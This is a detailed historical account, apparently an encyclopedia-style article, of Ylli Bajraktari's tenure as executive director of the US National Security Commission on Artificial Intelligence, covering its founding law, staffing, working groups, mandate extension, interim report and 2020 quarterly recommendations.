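# Ylli Bajraktari as Executive Director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

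## The law, money, staff and deadlines of the new commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that advised the US Congress and the President on AI and national security from 2019 to 2021. It had 15 commissioners, most of whom kept their jobs elsewhere. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Ylli Bajraktari (Yll in many of its records) was its executive director and ran the staff who arranged the meetings, gathered the evidence and prepared the reports. Much of what outsiders know about his daily work comes from his emails, which the government released in 2020, with many passages redacted, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued for them.

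### What Congress set up

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. The NDAA is the yearly defense policy law, and President Trump signed this one on 13 August 2018. Section 1051 made the commission an "independent establishment" in the executive branch. Judge Trevor McFadden explained in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this put it outside every department, including the Department of Defense, whose budget paid for it.

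The Secretary of Defense appointed two of the 15 commissioners and the Secretary of Commerce appointed one. The chairs and senior minority members of the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees in each chamber of Congress appointed the other twelve, one each. Senator Mark Warner first proposed a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, then withdrew the name and chose Chris Darby, head of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, Inside Defense reported. The final members came largely from technology companies and research institutes, and included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

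Schmidt had run Google from 2001 to 2011 and was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet. The vice chair, Robert Work, came from the defense side of the partnership that Congress had in mind. As deputy secretary of defense, he had overseen the Pentagon's daily business, and he was best known there for the "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to restore the American lead over rival powers in conventional weapons.

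Their assignment was to consider how the United States should advance AI to meet its "national security and defense needs". Congress broke this into ten items, which staff copied onto briefing slides that NSCAI (2020) later released. Several are about competition: the country's technological advantage, foreign investment, research spending and recruiting talent. Others concern ethics, data standards, the risks of military AI under the laws of war, and ways to manage the technology as it changes. The tenth is anything else the commission thought relevant to the common defense. The list excludes almost nothing, so the staff did much of the work of deciding what to leave out.

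The commission's funding was capped at $10 million. The Department of Defense's budget office moved that sum out of various defense accounts in a memo dated 26 December 2018, four months after the law was signed (Department of Defense, 2020). Under the original law, the commission would close on 1 October 2020. In January 2019, the trade publication C4ISRNET ran the headline *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future of artificial intelligence?* (2019).

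### A first report due before the first meeting

Congress wanted three reports, the first within 180 days of the law. That deadline was 9 February 2019, according to a records request that EPIC later filed in court as part of its *Index of Exhibits*. The commissioners did not meet until 11 March, 30 days after they had missed it.

Bajraktari later blamed the delay on the government shutdown "and other factors". The shutdown closed part of the federal government for 35 days from 22 December 2018, which is a fair excuse for some of the 210 days between the signing and the first meeting, but not for most of them. The money was not on its way until the shutdown had begun, and the full membership became public only on 18 January. Appointments were probably always going to be slow, because twelve legislators each had a seat to fill.

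The deadlines on the commission's slides also differed slightly from those in the law. The slides put the first report in May 2019 and added an annual report for August 2020. EPIC read the statute as requiring the final report by 13 August 2020, while McFadden wrote only that it had to come before the commission expired that October.

| Report | Due under section 1051 | Date on the commission's slides | What happened |
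|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 9 February 2019 | May 2019 | Sent to Congress on 31 July 2019 |
| Interim | August 2019 | August 2019 | Released in November 2019 |
| Final | August 2020 (EPIC), or before October 2020 (McFadden) | October 2020 | Up for commissioners' approval on 1 March 2021 |

The initial report was four pages long and mostly described the commission's activities and plans. Schmidt and Work promised "early substantive assessments" for the fall.

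### Bajraktari and the limits of his job

Bajraktari knew Work, the vice chair, well. He had been a country director at the Pentagon, responsible for policy toward particular countries, and had then served under Work, who was deputy secretary at the time. After that he was chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, President Trump's second national security adviser, and he also spent time at the National Defense University, a graduate institution for officers and officials. His experience was in getting decisions through large bureaucracies, and he had done no technical work on AI.

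It is unclear who appointed him, or on what day. He was certainly at work by the evening of 6 April 2019, when Schmidt asked him to send a study of 5G networks to the staff and commissioners. He forwarded it to the staff 14 minutes later. The message is in the same released file as Schmidt and Bajraktari's *Request for the extension of the Commission's mandate* (2020), and the other emails there show the limits of his discretion.

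Bajraktari handled outreach largely on his own and could arrange outside advice before telling his superiors. On 29 April he told Schmidt and Work about a call with academics at the University of Pennsylvania, adding that he usually spared them such summaries. The academics had offered to write a white paper on research funding, and he had already accepted and asked them to have it ready for the commission in October.

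Bajraktari asked Schmidt and Work before committing them personally. On 24 April someone he called an old friend, an aide to Senator Mitch McConnell, offered to assemble 70 to 100 Senate policy staffers for an hour's briefing on AI. Bajraktari asked both men, and they agreed the same afternoon. Senator Chuck Schumer had a draft bill that would have authorized $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate. When Schmidt wanted to reply to it in writing, Bajraktari offered to have the staff draft a reply by the end of the next day for Schmidt to send.

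The full membership decided the commission's public positions. In May the commissioner Jason Matheny circulated a $2.2 billion AI bill that two senators were about to introduce. Schmidt thought the commission should presumably support it strongly, but wrote to all the commissioners that this was "to be discussed". According to the initial report, the commissioners also chose how often to hold plenaries (meetings of all the members) and divided themselves into four working groups. They also had to approve the final report. A notice from NSCAI (2021) scheduled Bajraktari to give opening remarks at the approval meeting, but he had no vote.

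In practice, the division between chair and staff was less clear. On 13 May Schmidt forwarded a note from a Stanford undergraduate who wanted a summer position, and asked Bajraktari and a Pentagon official to find the student work. Bajraktari replied 40 minutes later, "Happy to accommodate," and gave the Pentagon official the first chance to take the student. The favor was small, but an executive director seems unlikely to refuse such a request from the chair.

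### From nine people to 29

The commission had almost no staff when its members first met. Six weeks later, on 24 April 2019, Bajraktari counted nine people in the first of his regular emails to the commissioners, and expected six more the following Monday (*Status Update*, 2020). By 13 May there were 16, and the initial report at the end of July gave a figure of about 20. In his 3 September update, which is in the released file that begins with NSCAI's *US vs China in AI Research* (2020), he reported 29: 17 direct hires, 11 detailees (employees on loan from other government agencies) and one intern. He could also call on 15 "special government employees", a legal category for outside experts who work part-time for the government.

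The initial report to Congress also states that most of the staff had been "appointed by late April". But at most ten of the eventual 20 were in place by the end of April, since at least six of the 16 people there on 13 May had arrived that month. "Appointed" may have meant that offers had gone out. Most of the staff who were supposed to produce the first report arrived after it was due.

The newcomers Bajraktari described in May came overwhelmingly from government. Two had worked for the leadership of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two at the State Department, one on cyber issues and one on arms control. Others came from the White House budget office and the House Armed Services Committee. The chief technology adviser had spent more than 30 years at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, working on pattern recognition, biometrics and AI. One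 recent graduate had studied AI and ethics at Carnegie Mellon. The newcomers knew how to write for an agency or a committee, but technical depth had to come mainly from the commissioners and the part-time experts. In June, Bajraktari thanked several commissioners for agreeing to mentor members of his staff.

Bajraktari organized the staff into three teams, for research and analysis, outreach and engagement, and operations. The research team supported the working groups by framing questions and finding experts to brief them. The outreach team dealt with Congress, the press, companies and universities. Tara Rigler, the director of strategy, communications and engagements, sent out the initial report with a press release and talking points. The operations team had to build an agency from nothing, which meant arranging email accounts, clearances, hotel rooms and money. Michael Gable, the chief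 of staff, handled much of this. Michael Lueptow, the general counsel, arrived from a Senate committee around the start of July, after the commission had held two plenaries and most of its early working group meetings. By 2021 the commission also had a designated federal officer, Angela Ponmakha, as the law on open advisory meetings requires.

More than a third of the September staff were detailees, borrowed from other agencies. This suits a body with a fixed end date, because a detailee usually arrives with a security clearance and a working knowledge of the agency under study, and has a job to go back to when the commission closes. It also saves the commission a lot of money if the home agency keeps paying the salary, which is common in such loans. If each staff member cost $200,000 a year in pay and benefits (an illustrative assumption), the 17 direct hires would cost $5.1 million over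 the 18 months from September 2019 to March 2021, about half the original budget. Paying the 11 detailees on the same terms would raise the total to $8.4 million.

The drawback of detailees is divided loyalty. The commission was supposed to tell the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies what they were doing badly, and a detailee from one of them would be criticizing a past and future employer. The agency could also call its people back. Both problems were less of a risk with direct hires, but they cost money and had to find other work by the time the commission ended, possibly sooner. A mix of 17 to 11 looks like a sensible way to balance these risks, though Bajraktari doesn't explain it as a choice in any of the emails from those months, and it may simply reflect who was available.

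Some recruiting was opportunistic. In late August Lucas Kunce, a Marine, published an opinion piece in the *New York Times* urging readers to answer the commission's public call for ideas. He had shown the staff the text beforehand. Within a week Bajraktari told commissioners he was arranging to bring Kunce in through Marine Corps reserve duty.

### Paperwork

To hear classified briefings, each commissioner needed the right clearance and then a "read-in", a formal admission to the particular compartments of secret information under discussion. Emails released by NSCAI (2020) show a staff member asking Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, and Katharina McFarland, a former Army acquisition chief, to come at 8:30 on a Friday morning in April to be read in before an intelligence briefing.

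A week before the second plenary, held in Cupertino, California, on 20 May, Bajraktari warned that some commissioners had still not submitted their paperwork and would have to stay out of the morning session until lunch. It is not known whether the forms came in on time or anyone had to wait at the hotel. On 24 April, 13 May and 28 May, he asked commissioners to set up their official email accounts, which two had still not done by the last of those dates. In the 28 May message, he also asked the commissioners to pay Gable back $35 for breakfast and lunch.

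### Asking for five more months

On 22 April 2019, six weeks after the first meeting, Bajraktari wrote to Schmidt and Work for permission to ask the armed services committees for more time. He wanted the mandate to run to March 2021 instead of October 2020.

He gave two reasons. First, because the commission had started only on 11 March, extra months would let it use the "down periods" in the calendar, meaning the summers and the weeks when elections halt work in Washington. Second, the report would be largely complete by December 2020, and the staff could spend the time until March "socializing" it (talking people through it before and after release) with the incoming administration. Under the original date, the commission would have shut down 33 days before the presidential election, leaving nobody to explain the findings to the winner.

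He also had to get the extension into the chairman's mark, the draft of the NDAA that a committee's chair puts forward for the other members to amend, within a couple of weeks, because the committees had already begun drafting. If he missed it, the next regular chance would be the following year's bill, which might well not pass before the commission expired.

Schmidt answered ten minutes later, "Completely agree." Work wrote that he and Bajraktari had already talked about it and that he supported the idea. So Bajraktari had settled the matter with Work, his former boss, before he put it in writing to Schmidt, the chair. At 9:43 Schmidt confirmed the approval. Work then asked, "Am I missing something?" The rest of the exchange is redacted, so the reason for his question is unknown.

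Two days later he told the other commissioners, but gave them a different reason. He cited the delay from the shutdown and other factors, and did not mention the election or the incoming administration, although his argument to Schmidt and Work had mostly been about when the report would come out. Both reasons can be true. Section 1051 appointed commissioners for the life of the commission, so extending the commission would, on paper, extend their terms too. He proposed telling them that an extension would not automatically commit them to stay, and that he would discuss it with each of them later. He did not ask for more money in his email.

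The committees agreed to the extension, and by June it was section 1083 of the House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500* (2019), its version of the next NDAA. The commission's first report was four months overdue by the committee's drafting session on 12 June. At that session, Representative Elise Stefanik, who had introduced the legislation behind the commission, said she had "never seen a federal commission move so fast".

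Bajraktari's staff planned for an extension before Congress voted on it. A project plan that he sent to commissioners on 23 July included a "recommendation phase" from November 2020 to March 2021, entirely after the commission's legal closing date at the time. In early December McFadden noted that the Senate's bill, S. 1790, would extend the commission through March 2021 but was not yet law. President Trump signed it on 20 December, according to the White House's *Bill Announcement* (2019).

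The commission disbanded in October 2021, when its mandate ran out, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. Congress had therefore extended it about seven months past the date Bajraktari originally requested, either in the December 2019 act or later. The final report kept to the schedule in the April email. Commissioners were to approve it on 1 March 2021, almost six weeks after President Biden took office, and the staff then had until the autumn to promote it.

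## Working groups and the interim report of November 2019

The full commission met only four times in 2019. Between those meetings, small working groups of commissioners did most of the inquiry with help from Bajraktari's staff, and their findings went into the November interim report.

### Five groups become four

At the first plenary, on 11 March, commissioners voted for five working groups and chose which to join, according to meeting summaries that EPIC later filed in court. One group was to study how AI could benefit citizens and the economy. On 24 April, in his first status update, *NSCAI*, Bajraktari (2019) told commissioners that this group, whose subject was now public-private partnerships, would close after a single meeting. The subject would continue as a "special project", a staff-led study of a question that cut across the groups. The group met in Silicon Valley on 7 May, and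 on 13 May he reported that it had disbanded. A week later, the commissioners formally agreed to have four groups and endorsed the staff's proposal for three special projects.

The group's three members (Mignon Clyburn, Andy Jassy and Steve Chien) each belonged to another working group, so none was left without one. The group was meant to consider the benefits of AI for the whole economy, while the project that replaced it had a narrower subject, cooperation between the Department of Defense and technology suppliers.

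| Working group | Commissioners, leader first |
|---|---|
| 1. AI research | Andrew Moore (Google), Eric Schmidt, Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
| 2. National security applications | Safra Catz (Oracle), Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), Katharina McFarland (former Army acquisition chief), Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory) |
| 3. Workforce | José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), Robert Work, William Mark (SRI International), Mignon Clyburn (former federal communications commissioner) |
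| 4. International competitiveness and cooperation | Jason Matheny (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners) |

The special projects covered partnerships, data and ethics. For the partnerships project, staff visited a naval warfare center in Crane, Indiana, to look at defense innovation outside Silicon Valley. The commission's chief technology adviser led the data project and divided it to match the four working groups: data for research, for operations, for training workers and for sharing with allies. The data project included a one-day workshop in September.

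The ethics project started late. Griffiths and Matheny supported it, and two outside ethicists advised it. In May Bajraktari expected a first briefing in July, but it slipped to September and then to 10 October. That was too late to shape the draft of the interim report, which had been due 13 days earlier. The staff had, however, been consulting people on AI principles, bias and autonomous weapons since at least June.

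### How a meeting became a chapter

The staff began each cycle by proposing a topic, writing a discussion paper or agenda and inviting people to brief the group. After the meeting they wrote a "summary of conclusions", which listed what the commissioners had discussed or agreed and what the staff had to do next. The group leaders reported to the next plenary. Over the summer the staff also wrote a research memo for each group on what the group had learned. Commissioners reviewed the memos in September, and a writing team then worked them into the interim report.

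The government later released three of the summaries in a file that opens with NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research Summary of Conclusions* (2019). Readers can use them to trace some findings from the meetings to the published text.

On 28 June Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz spent four hours at the Pentagon on federal research funding. They heard that in 2018 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most academic computer science, had funded $165 million of highly rated proposals and turned down another $190 million for lack of money. Funding all of them would have taken a little over twice what it spent. The commissioners almost certainly relied on these figures when they wrote in November that the NSF's budget for basic AI research would need to double just to cover the best proposals. NSCAI (2020) listed a 54-page second draft of the group's research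 memo, dated 11 September, among the records it withheld, and the matching chapter of the interim report is five pages long.

The applications group met for a full day on 9 September, and officials from each military service described their AI projects and how they bought technology. Several of the group's conclusions reached the interim report almost unchanged, including the complaint that small, successful projects were not producing a "critical mass for organizational change". Another conclusion changed considerably. It appears in the group's summary as "Trustworthy and reliable AI is an operational necessity", but the published judgment begins "Rapidly fielding AI is an operational necessity" and then calls for investment in reliable systems. The group had also proposed that, as a minimum standard for adoption, a system should decide faster than a human and at least as accurately, with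 adequate assurance of safety. The published passage on fielding has no such standard, and the commissioners instead warned against using technical hurdles as "excuses for inaction".

The schedule left little time for reconsideration. The staff promised a draft of the whole report by 27 September, 18 days after the applications and workforce groups met, and a call with commissioners the following week. The research group's last meeting was scheduled for 26 September, the day before the draft was due.

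### Status updates and the three phases

Commissioners busy running companies and laboratories could follow this work through Bajraktari's status updates. He sent nine between 24 April and 3 September, most of them drafted by staff members. The updates usually covered the progress of each group and project, arrangements for the next plenary, outside organizations the staff had met, and new arrivals. He put urgent requests at the top in capitals and linked to agendas, summaries and a spreadsheet of outside meetings, of which there had been more than 80 by 1 July.

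He also used the updates to set deadlines and ask for comments. Their tone was consistently cheerful. He called plenaries "excellent" and briefings "very successful", so the updates are more reliable as a record of what the staff were doing than of how well it was going.

The staff worked out a timeline for the first phase of the inquiry at an all-day retreat on 10 May, and ten days later the commissioners agreed to three phases. They would mostly listen during the assessment phase, which ran until November 2019. An analysis phase would fill most of 2020, and the recommendation phase would follow that winter. According to the commission's summary of the May plenary, initial judgments were to come in the analysis phase. But Congress wanted an interim report at the end of the assessment phase, so the commissioners had to publish judgments earlier than their plan called for.

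### A thin first report and a list of beliefs

The initial report of 31 July avoided that problem by offering no judgments. "There's not a lot of substance in the report," Work told journalists that day, according to C4ISRNET (2019). He explained that the technology was moving fast and the commissioners did not want to have to revise early recommendations. The text had changed little from the draft released by NSCAI (2019); one edit changed the description of the commission's staff from "strong" to "professional". Two days later Bajraktari told commissioners, without mentioning Work's remark, that submitting the report had been "a great success" and that press coverage was accurate.

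The commissioners had approved the draft on 11 July. At the same plenary, Schmidt asked for a shared document listing in bullet points "what the group currently believes to be true". Bajraktari circulated the result, called "framework beliefs", on 2 August and asked for comments by 1 September. He explained that it contained only claims and judgments, without evidence or analysis, and that the staff would develop it into a framework for the November report. The research memos the staff were writing at the same time would supply the "meat".

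Listing conclusions before the evidence was an odd way to run an inquiry, and it risked turning the memos into a search for support. But Schmidt and Work wanted consensus on every recommendation, preferably unanimity, and the 15 commissioners had met only three times. The lists helped them find out where they disagreed, because it is much easier to object to a bullet point than to a 54-page memo.

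The number of commissioners who replied is unknown. Emails released by NSCAI show that one sent general comments on 24 August, apologizing for "the Spam" because it was unclear how to add them to the document. Jassy returned a marked-up copy late on 2 September, a day after the deadline.

The commission also asked outsiders for ideas through a call for papers, which Schmidt and Work published on 18 July in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about national security. The call listed five questions. The first response, on 16 August, was Eric Lofgren's "A Guide to Not Killing or Mutilating AI Research", and Jonathan Clifford's article on how AI would change war followed on 2 September. The call was an easy way to reach defense specialists but a poor substitute for public consultation. EPIC objected that authors had to follow the magazine's submission rules and could not comment on other subjects.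 The commission did not invite comments from the general public until May 2020, in its *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

### Seven principles and 27 judgments

The commissioners approved the interim report unanimously on 24 October and released it on 4 November. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) has 52 pages of main text, built around seven principles and 27 "initial consensus judgments". The judgments fall under five "lines of effort", or broad areas of government action.

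The first two principles are that global leadership in AI is a national security priority and that adopting AI for defense is urgent. The third is that companies and government share responsibility for the country's security, and the fourth is that people are "still essential". The fifth is that the country must preserve free inquiry, so any restrictions on technology should be narrow and tied to specific threats. The sixth is that ethics and strategic necessity are compatible, and the seventh is that American uses of AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

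Few American officials would have rejected any of these as worded. The argument for the sixth is the most contentious. The commissioners worried that debate would "paralyze AI development", and wrote that failing to develop AI raised as many ethical problems as deploying it. They reasoned that reliable systems could protect American troops and spare civilians by making attacks more discriminating. This argument assumes reliability, but elsewhere in the report they described current AI as brittle in unfamiliar conditions.

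The commissioners wanted federal spending on AI research to be "multiple times greater than current levels". The administration had requested $973 million for non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2020. Federal funding for computer science had risen 12.7 percent in five years, while tenure-track positions in the field had grown 118 percent. The commissioners also favored regional research clusters, more flexible grants, clearer priorities for security research and less bureaucracy in government laboratories. The case for more money is good, but their clearest measure of unmet need, the NSF's unfunded proposals, supports doubling the funding, not the larger increase they called for.

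**Applications.** The commissioners' main finding was that bureaucracy, more than technology, kept AI out of use. In one example, a program takes two weeks to develop, but getting permission to use the data takes over six months. Approval to run it on an existing network takes another six months to a year, and each round of updates takes several more months. The Pentagon had more than 600 AI projects by one estimate, but struggled to turn experiments into permanent, funded programs. The commissioners called for leadership from the top, a different way of buying software, and better data and computing infrastructure. They also wanted agencies to use ordinary commercial AI in their back offices.

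**Talent.** The commissioners judged that agencies already had most of the legal powers they needed to hire AI experts, but that cautious personnel offices underused them. They suggested testing service members' coding skills the way foreign-language skills are tested, and paying extra for proficiency. Two of their seven judgments on talent were that universities could not meet student demand for computer science and that the United States depended heavily on foreign students and workers. The workforce group was only beginning to look at education and immigration on 9 September, so these two judgments probably rest more on published research than on the group's own inquiry.

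To protect technology, the commissioners supported export controls on the machines that make semiconductors. About 90 percent of that industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so controls could work if the three acted together, but would mainly hurt American firms if the United States acted alone. Controls on particular items were poorly suited to AI software, because much of the code was public and had many uses. The commissioners proposed looking more closely at who would use a product and for what. They also wanted trusted access to advanced chips, and cooperation between universities and law enforcement that would reduce espionage without closing off research.

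The commissioners proposed a network of allies to share data, research and talent, and early work to keep allied military systems compatible. They were also open to talks with China and Russia on AI safety, and were considering whether to seek an agreement against letting AI authorize a nuclear launch, though they conceded that it might be impossible to verify.

The commissioners left much for the final report. They did not yet recommend major reorganizations or rank investments with dollar figures. They took no position on lethal autonomous weapons because they wanted to hear more views first, and they put off deciding which ties with Chinese researchers and companies to cut. A classified annex was still in draft in January 2020, when the commissioners approved a staff proposal to realign the working groups.

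### Matching the groups to the lines of effort

The interim report has one more line of effort than there were working groups. The likely correspondence is as follows.

| Line of effort | Judgments | Likely main source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Invest in AI research and development | 5 | Research group |
| 2. Apply AI to national security missions | 7 | Applications group, data project |
| 3. Train and recruit AI talent | 7 | Workforce group |
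| 4. Protect and build upon US technology advantages | 4 | International group, plenary briefings |
| 5. Marshal global AI cooperation | 4 | International group |

The released summaries support the first three rows, though not for every judgment. For example, the criticism of military laboratories is in the research chapter, but the applications group's staff spent the summer visiting those laboratories.

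The last two rows are less certain. The international group was responsible for both competitiveness and cooperation, which correspond to lines four and five. But the FBI and intelligence agencies had also briefed the whole commission on threats to American research at the July plenary, and the fourth line may have come as much from those briefings. The two lines seem to have been separated late, since in July the commissioners were still planning a conference with four panels, one for each working group.

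The commissioners called ethics a priority across all five lines of effort and did not give it a line of its own. It had a separate two-page chapter with no numbered or highlighted judgments. The partnerships project probably contributed to an appendix on why technology companies found the Pentagon a difficult customer.

### The release and the conference

The conference, "Strength Through Innovation", took place on 5 November, the day after the release. In July the commissioners had approved the staff's proposal for it, with speakers from universities, industry and government on each panel. In August Bajraktari asked commissioners to mention it to any members of Congress they spoke to. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, attended, judging by a photograph credited to Clyburn in the Red Team Analysis Society's *U.S. National Security Commission for Artificial Intelligence Interim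 report* (2019). Matheny had said the commissioners would present their assessments and get feedback, but the audience had only a day to read them beforehand.

The leaders stressed urgency and unity. "We've got to get this right. It's not optional," Schmidt told reporters in Arlington, according to CDRinfo. In the press release, he called the group "a pro-America Commission" and promised that the final report would explain how to win the competition. Work said the commission had concentrated on the most urgent challenges and the most promising opportunities (Tadjdeh, 2019).

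The press release also quoted Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, who praised the administration's "whole of government approach" to AI. It did not convey how critical the report was. In the report, the commissioners concluded that the government was failing to turn its AI strategies into security advantages, and criticized a proposed 5 percent cut to federal research funding.

### Early assessments

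The warmest reviews came from organizations close to the commission. *Artificial Intel* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, found "a lot to like" and praised the commissioners' "clear-eyed" view of competition with China and Russia. Work was a senior counselor at CNAS, and at least four of the commission's 16 listed advisers had written for it. The commission also had a 50-page draft of CNAS's AI report in September, according to an index of withheld records from NSCAI (2020). The praise may well have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of how independent experts saw the interim report.

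An assessment from CSET, the Georgetown University center that Matheny directed, was also favorable, calling the recommendations "deservedly bold" and noting that the executive branch could carry out some of them without major new funding. But on the work of Matheny's own group, it suggested that the commissioners might have been too pessimistic about sharing data with allies, because American and allied approaches to privacy were converging. EPIC also raised privacy in its criticism, but it feared that the commissioners wanted to weaken protections.

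*The U.S. needs to “get AI right” — and fast — says government group* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, summarizes an interview in which the center's Ryan Budish compared the seven principles with other high-level statements about AI. He saw "a big gap" between endorsing human rights and making difficult trade-offs in the design of a system. His criticism is fair to the principles and the ethics chapter, but less so to the chapters on hiring and procurement, where the commissioners identified particular rules and delays.

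By May 2020 the commission had made ethics a sixth line of effort, with four judgments of its own. One judgment, that "systems should be designed with ethics in mind" from the earliest phase, came almost word for word from the November chapter and did no more to resolve the trade-offs.

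## The 2020 quarterly recommendations and the final report

Work told reporters that the commission planned to release its detailed recommendations gradually rather than save them all for the final report in March 2021. If the commissioners had waited, they would have missed a year of legislation. The proposals might then not have appeared until the budget for fiscal year 2023, according to C4ISRNET's *5 concerns the US must tackle to compete in AI* (2019).

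The commission hurried because of the NDAA's calendar. The President usually sends Congress a budget request in February, the armed services committees draft their bills in the spring, and the two chambers agree on a final text late in the year. A proposal for the fiscal year 2021 act had the best chance if it reached the committees in the first half of 2020. The commissioners had been aiming at that act since May 2019, when they agreed that the interim report should include any recommendations they had ready by November, according to a meeting summary from NSCAI (2020). The 2021 act was also the last NDAA due to pass before their extended mandate ran out.

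In March 2020 the commission began publishing recommendations every quarter. It wrote in *First Quarter Recommendations* (NSCAI, 2020) that holding its ideas back for another year "will not serve the national interest". That September, Schmidt, Work and colleagues told a House subcommittee in *Joint Written Testimony* (2020) that they had chosen this approach in coordination with both armed services committees, which would write the legislation.

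### The record of earlier commissions

The commissioners knew from the start that most advice of this kind fails. In January 2019, two months before their first meeting, they received a memo from Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, and Christopher Kirchhoff, who worked for Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff 2019) drew on a database of all 55 national security commissions the US government created between 1981 and 2009. Tama and Kirchhoff also briefed the commissioners at the first plenary.

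NSCAI was what they called an agenda commission, one that proposes new policy on an issue too complex for the usual political process. They distinguished these from crisis commissions, which investigate a disaster such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Key recommendations | Crisis commissions | Agenda commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 56% | 31% |
| Partly adopted | 15% | 17% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 52% |

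A disaster puts pressure on politicians to change something. An agenda commission works without that pressure and often has to overcome people who benefit from the existing arrangements. Tama and Kirchhoff wrote that "a betting political scientist" would expect some government action on about half of NSCAI's recommendations. But results varied widely among agenda commissions, and Tama and Kirchhoff argued that a commission's own work mattered at least as much as its circumstances. In their view, it needed expertise, political credibility and allies, and it should recruit those allies while its work was still under way.

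They also advised making full use of "two marquee moments", the interim and final recommendations. The commissioners departed from this by issuing three more sets of recommendations between the two. The government redacted nearly all of the specific advice on staffing and coalitions, so it is hard to know how closely Bajraktari followed it.

### Finding allies in Congress

Bajraktari was recruiting allies early. On 6 May 2019 he and his staff met aides to McConnell and Schumer, the Senate's majority and minority leaders, and he described the meeting in his correspondence with Schmidt. Schumer's aide told them about the senator's research bill, and Bajraktari wrote that "we will synchronize our efforts". McConnell's aide wanted the commission to introduce its members to important legislators in both chambers, which Bajraktari said was already the basis of his plan.

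The two aides renewed the April offer of a briefing for Senate staff, now called "AI 101", and offered to introduce the commission to their House counterparts. Bajraktari's team then arranged to brief the commission's oversight committees, presumably so that they would not hear about the meeting from someone else.

Schmidt and Work gave the resulting briefings to House and Senate staff on 28 June, about nine weeks after the original offer. The leadership offices in each chamber organized them on a bipartisan basis, and the commission's staff wrote the talking points. Bajraktari told commissioners that turnout was "impressively high". His staff also looked for openings in other committees. After the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes on 13 June, the staff planned to stay in touch with the committee's leaders in case those leaders drafted a bill.

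Legislative staff do much of the drafting of a bill as long as the NDAA, so it made sense to brief them. But the commission's most useful allies were probably the legislators who had created it. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik led the subcommittee that heard the September 2020 testimony, and the witnesses thanked them for advancing a number of the recommendations. According to MeriTalk, Stefanik said in March 2021 that she was proud to have put many of the recommendations into the previous year's NDAA, and promised to do the same with many from the final report.

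### Three sets of recommendations

| Set | Published | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | March 2020 | More than 45 (estimate) | Research funding, defense applications, workforce, chips and 5G, allies, ethics, threats (classified) |
| Second quarter | July 2020 | 35 | Defense research, defense applications, workforce, export controls and investment screening, the State Department, ethics |
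| Third quarter | October 2020 | 66 | Research, national security applications, talent, technology advantages, global cooperation and ethics |

In the September testimony, Schmidt and colleagues counted "over 80" recommendations so far. Subtracting the 35 from July gives an estimate of more than 45 for the first set.

The first set of recommendations was the most closely matched to the budget. The commissioners wanted Congress to double federal funding for non-defense AI research to $2 billion in fiscal year 2021, a year earlier than the Trump administration planned. They also proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students access to computing power and large datasets that mostly belonged to companies. For the Pentagon, they recommended a steering committee on emerging technology, led jointly by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the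 Joint Chiefs and the principal deputy director of national intelligence. They also wanted the military's entrance test to measure computational thinking. One appendix contained draft legislative language and another contained a funding table.

The commissioners unanimously approved the second set of recommendations on 20 July, at a meeting they livestreamed after losing a court case over secrecy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). They sent it to the President and Congress two days later. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) includes two of their more ambitious ideas for hiring: a national academy to train technologists for government, and a reserve corps of private-sector experts who would serve part-time. It is also more specific about export controls than the interim report. The commissioners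 named two kinds of lithography machine, which print the circuits on advanced chips, and urged the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep these machines from China.

The third set went to the President and Congress on 13 October. In NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president. They asked for $8.05 billion over five years to fund 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 graduate fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions in science and technology. They also wanted a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories and their equipment. The chapter on talent had 28 of the 66 recommendations, more than twice as many as any other chapter.

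Schmidt told reporters that the commission had timed the third set to influence that year's NDAA and to reach both presidential campaigns, according to Breaking Defense (2020). October was late for influencing the NDAA, because both chambers had written their versions by mid-September and anything new would have had to enter during the final negotiations. The commissioners seem to have known this, since they addressed some proposals explicitly to the fiscal year 2022 act. Reaching the campaigns was more realistic, and it matched Bajraktari's April 2019 argument for extending the commission's mandate past the election.

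Some commissioners and staff also wrote papers in 2020 on AI and the pandemic. Four commissioners issued the first, on privacy and ethics in computing applications for fighting COVID-19. A later paper was *Mitigating Economic Impacts of the Covid 19 Pandemic*. Both carried the commission's name but expressed only the views of the people who worked on them. This let the commission respond quickly to the crisis without all 15 members having to agree.

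### Why 71 recommendations became 66

Sources give three different totals for the commission's October 2020 recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *AI National Security Commission Presents 80 Recommendations in Interim Report* gives the number of drafts sent to the commissioners, which was 80. MeriTalk reported that the commissioners approved 71 on 8 October. The published document contains 66 numbered recommendations across its five chapters (8, 7, 28, 12 and 11).

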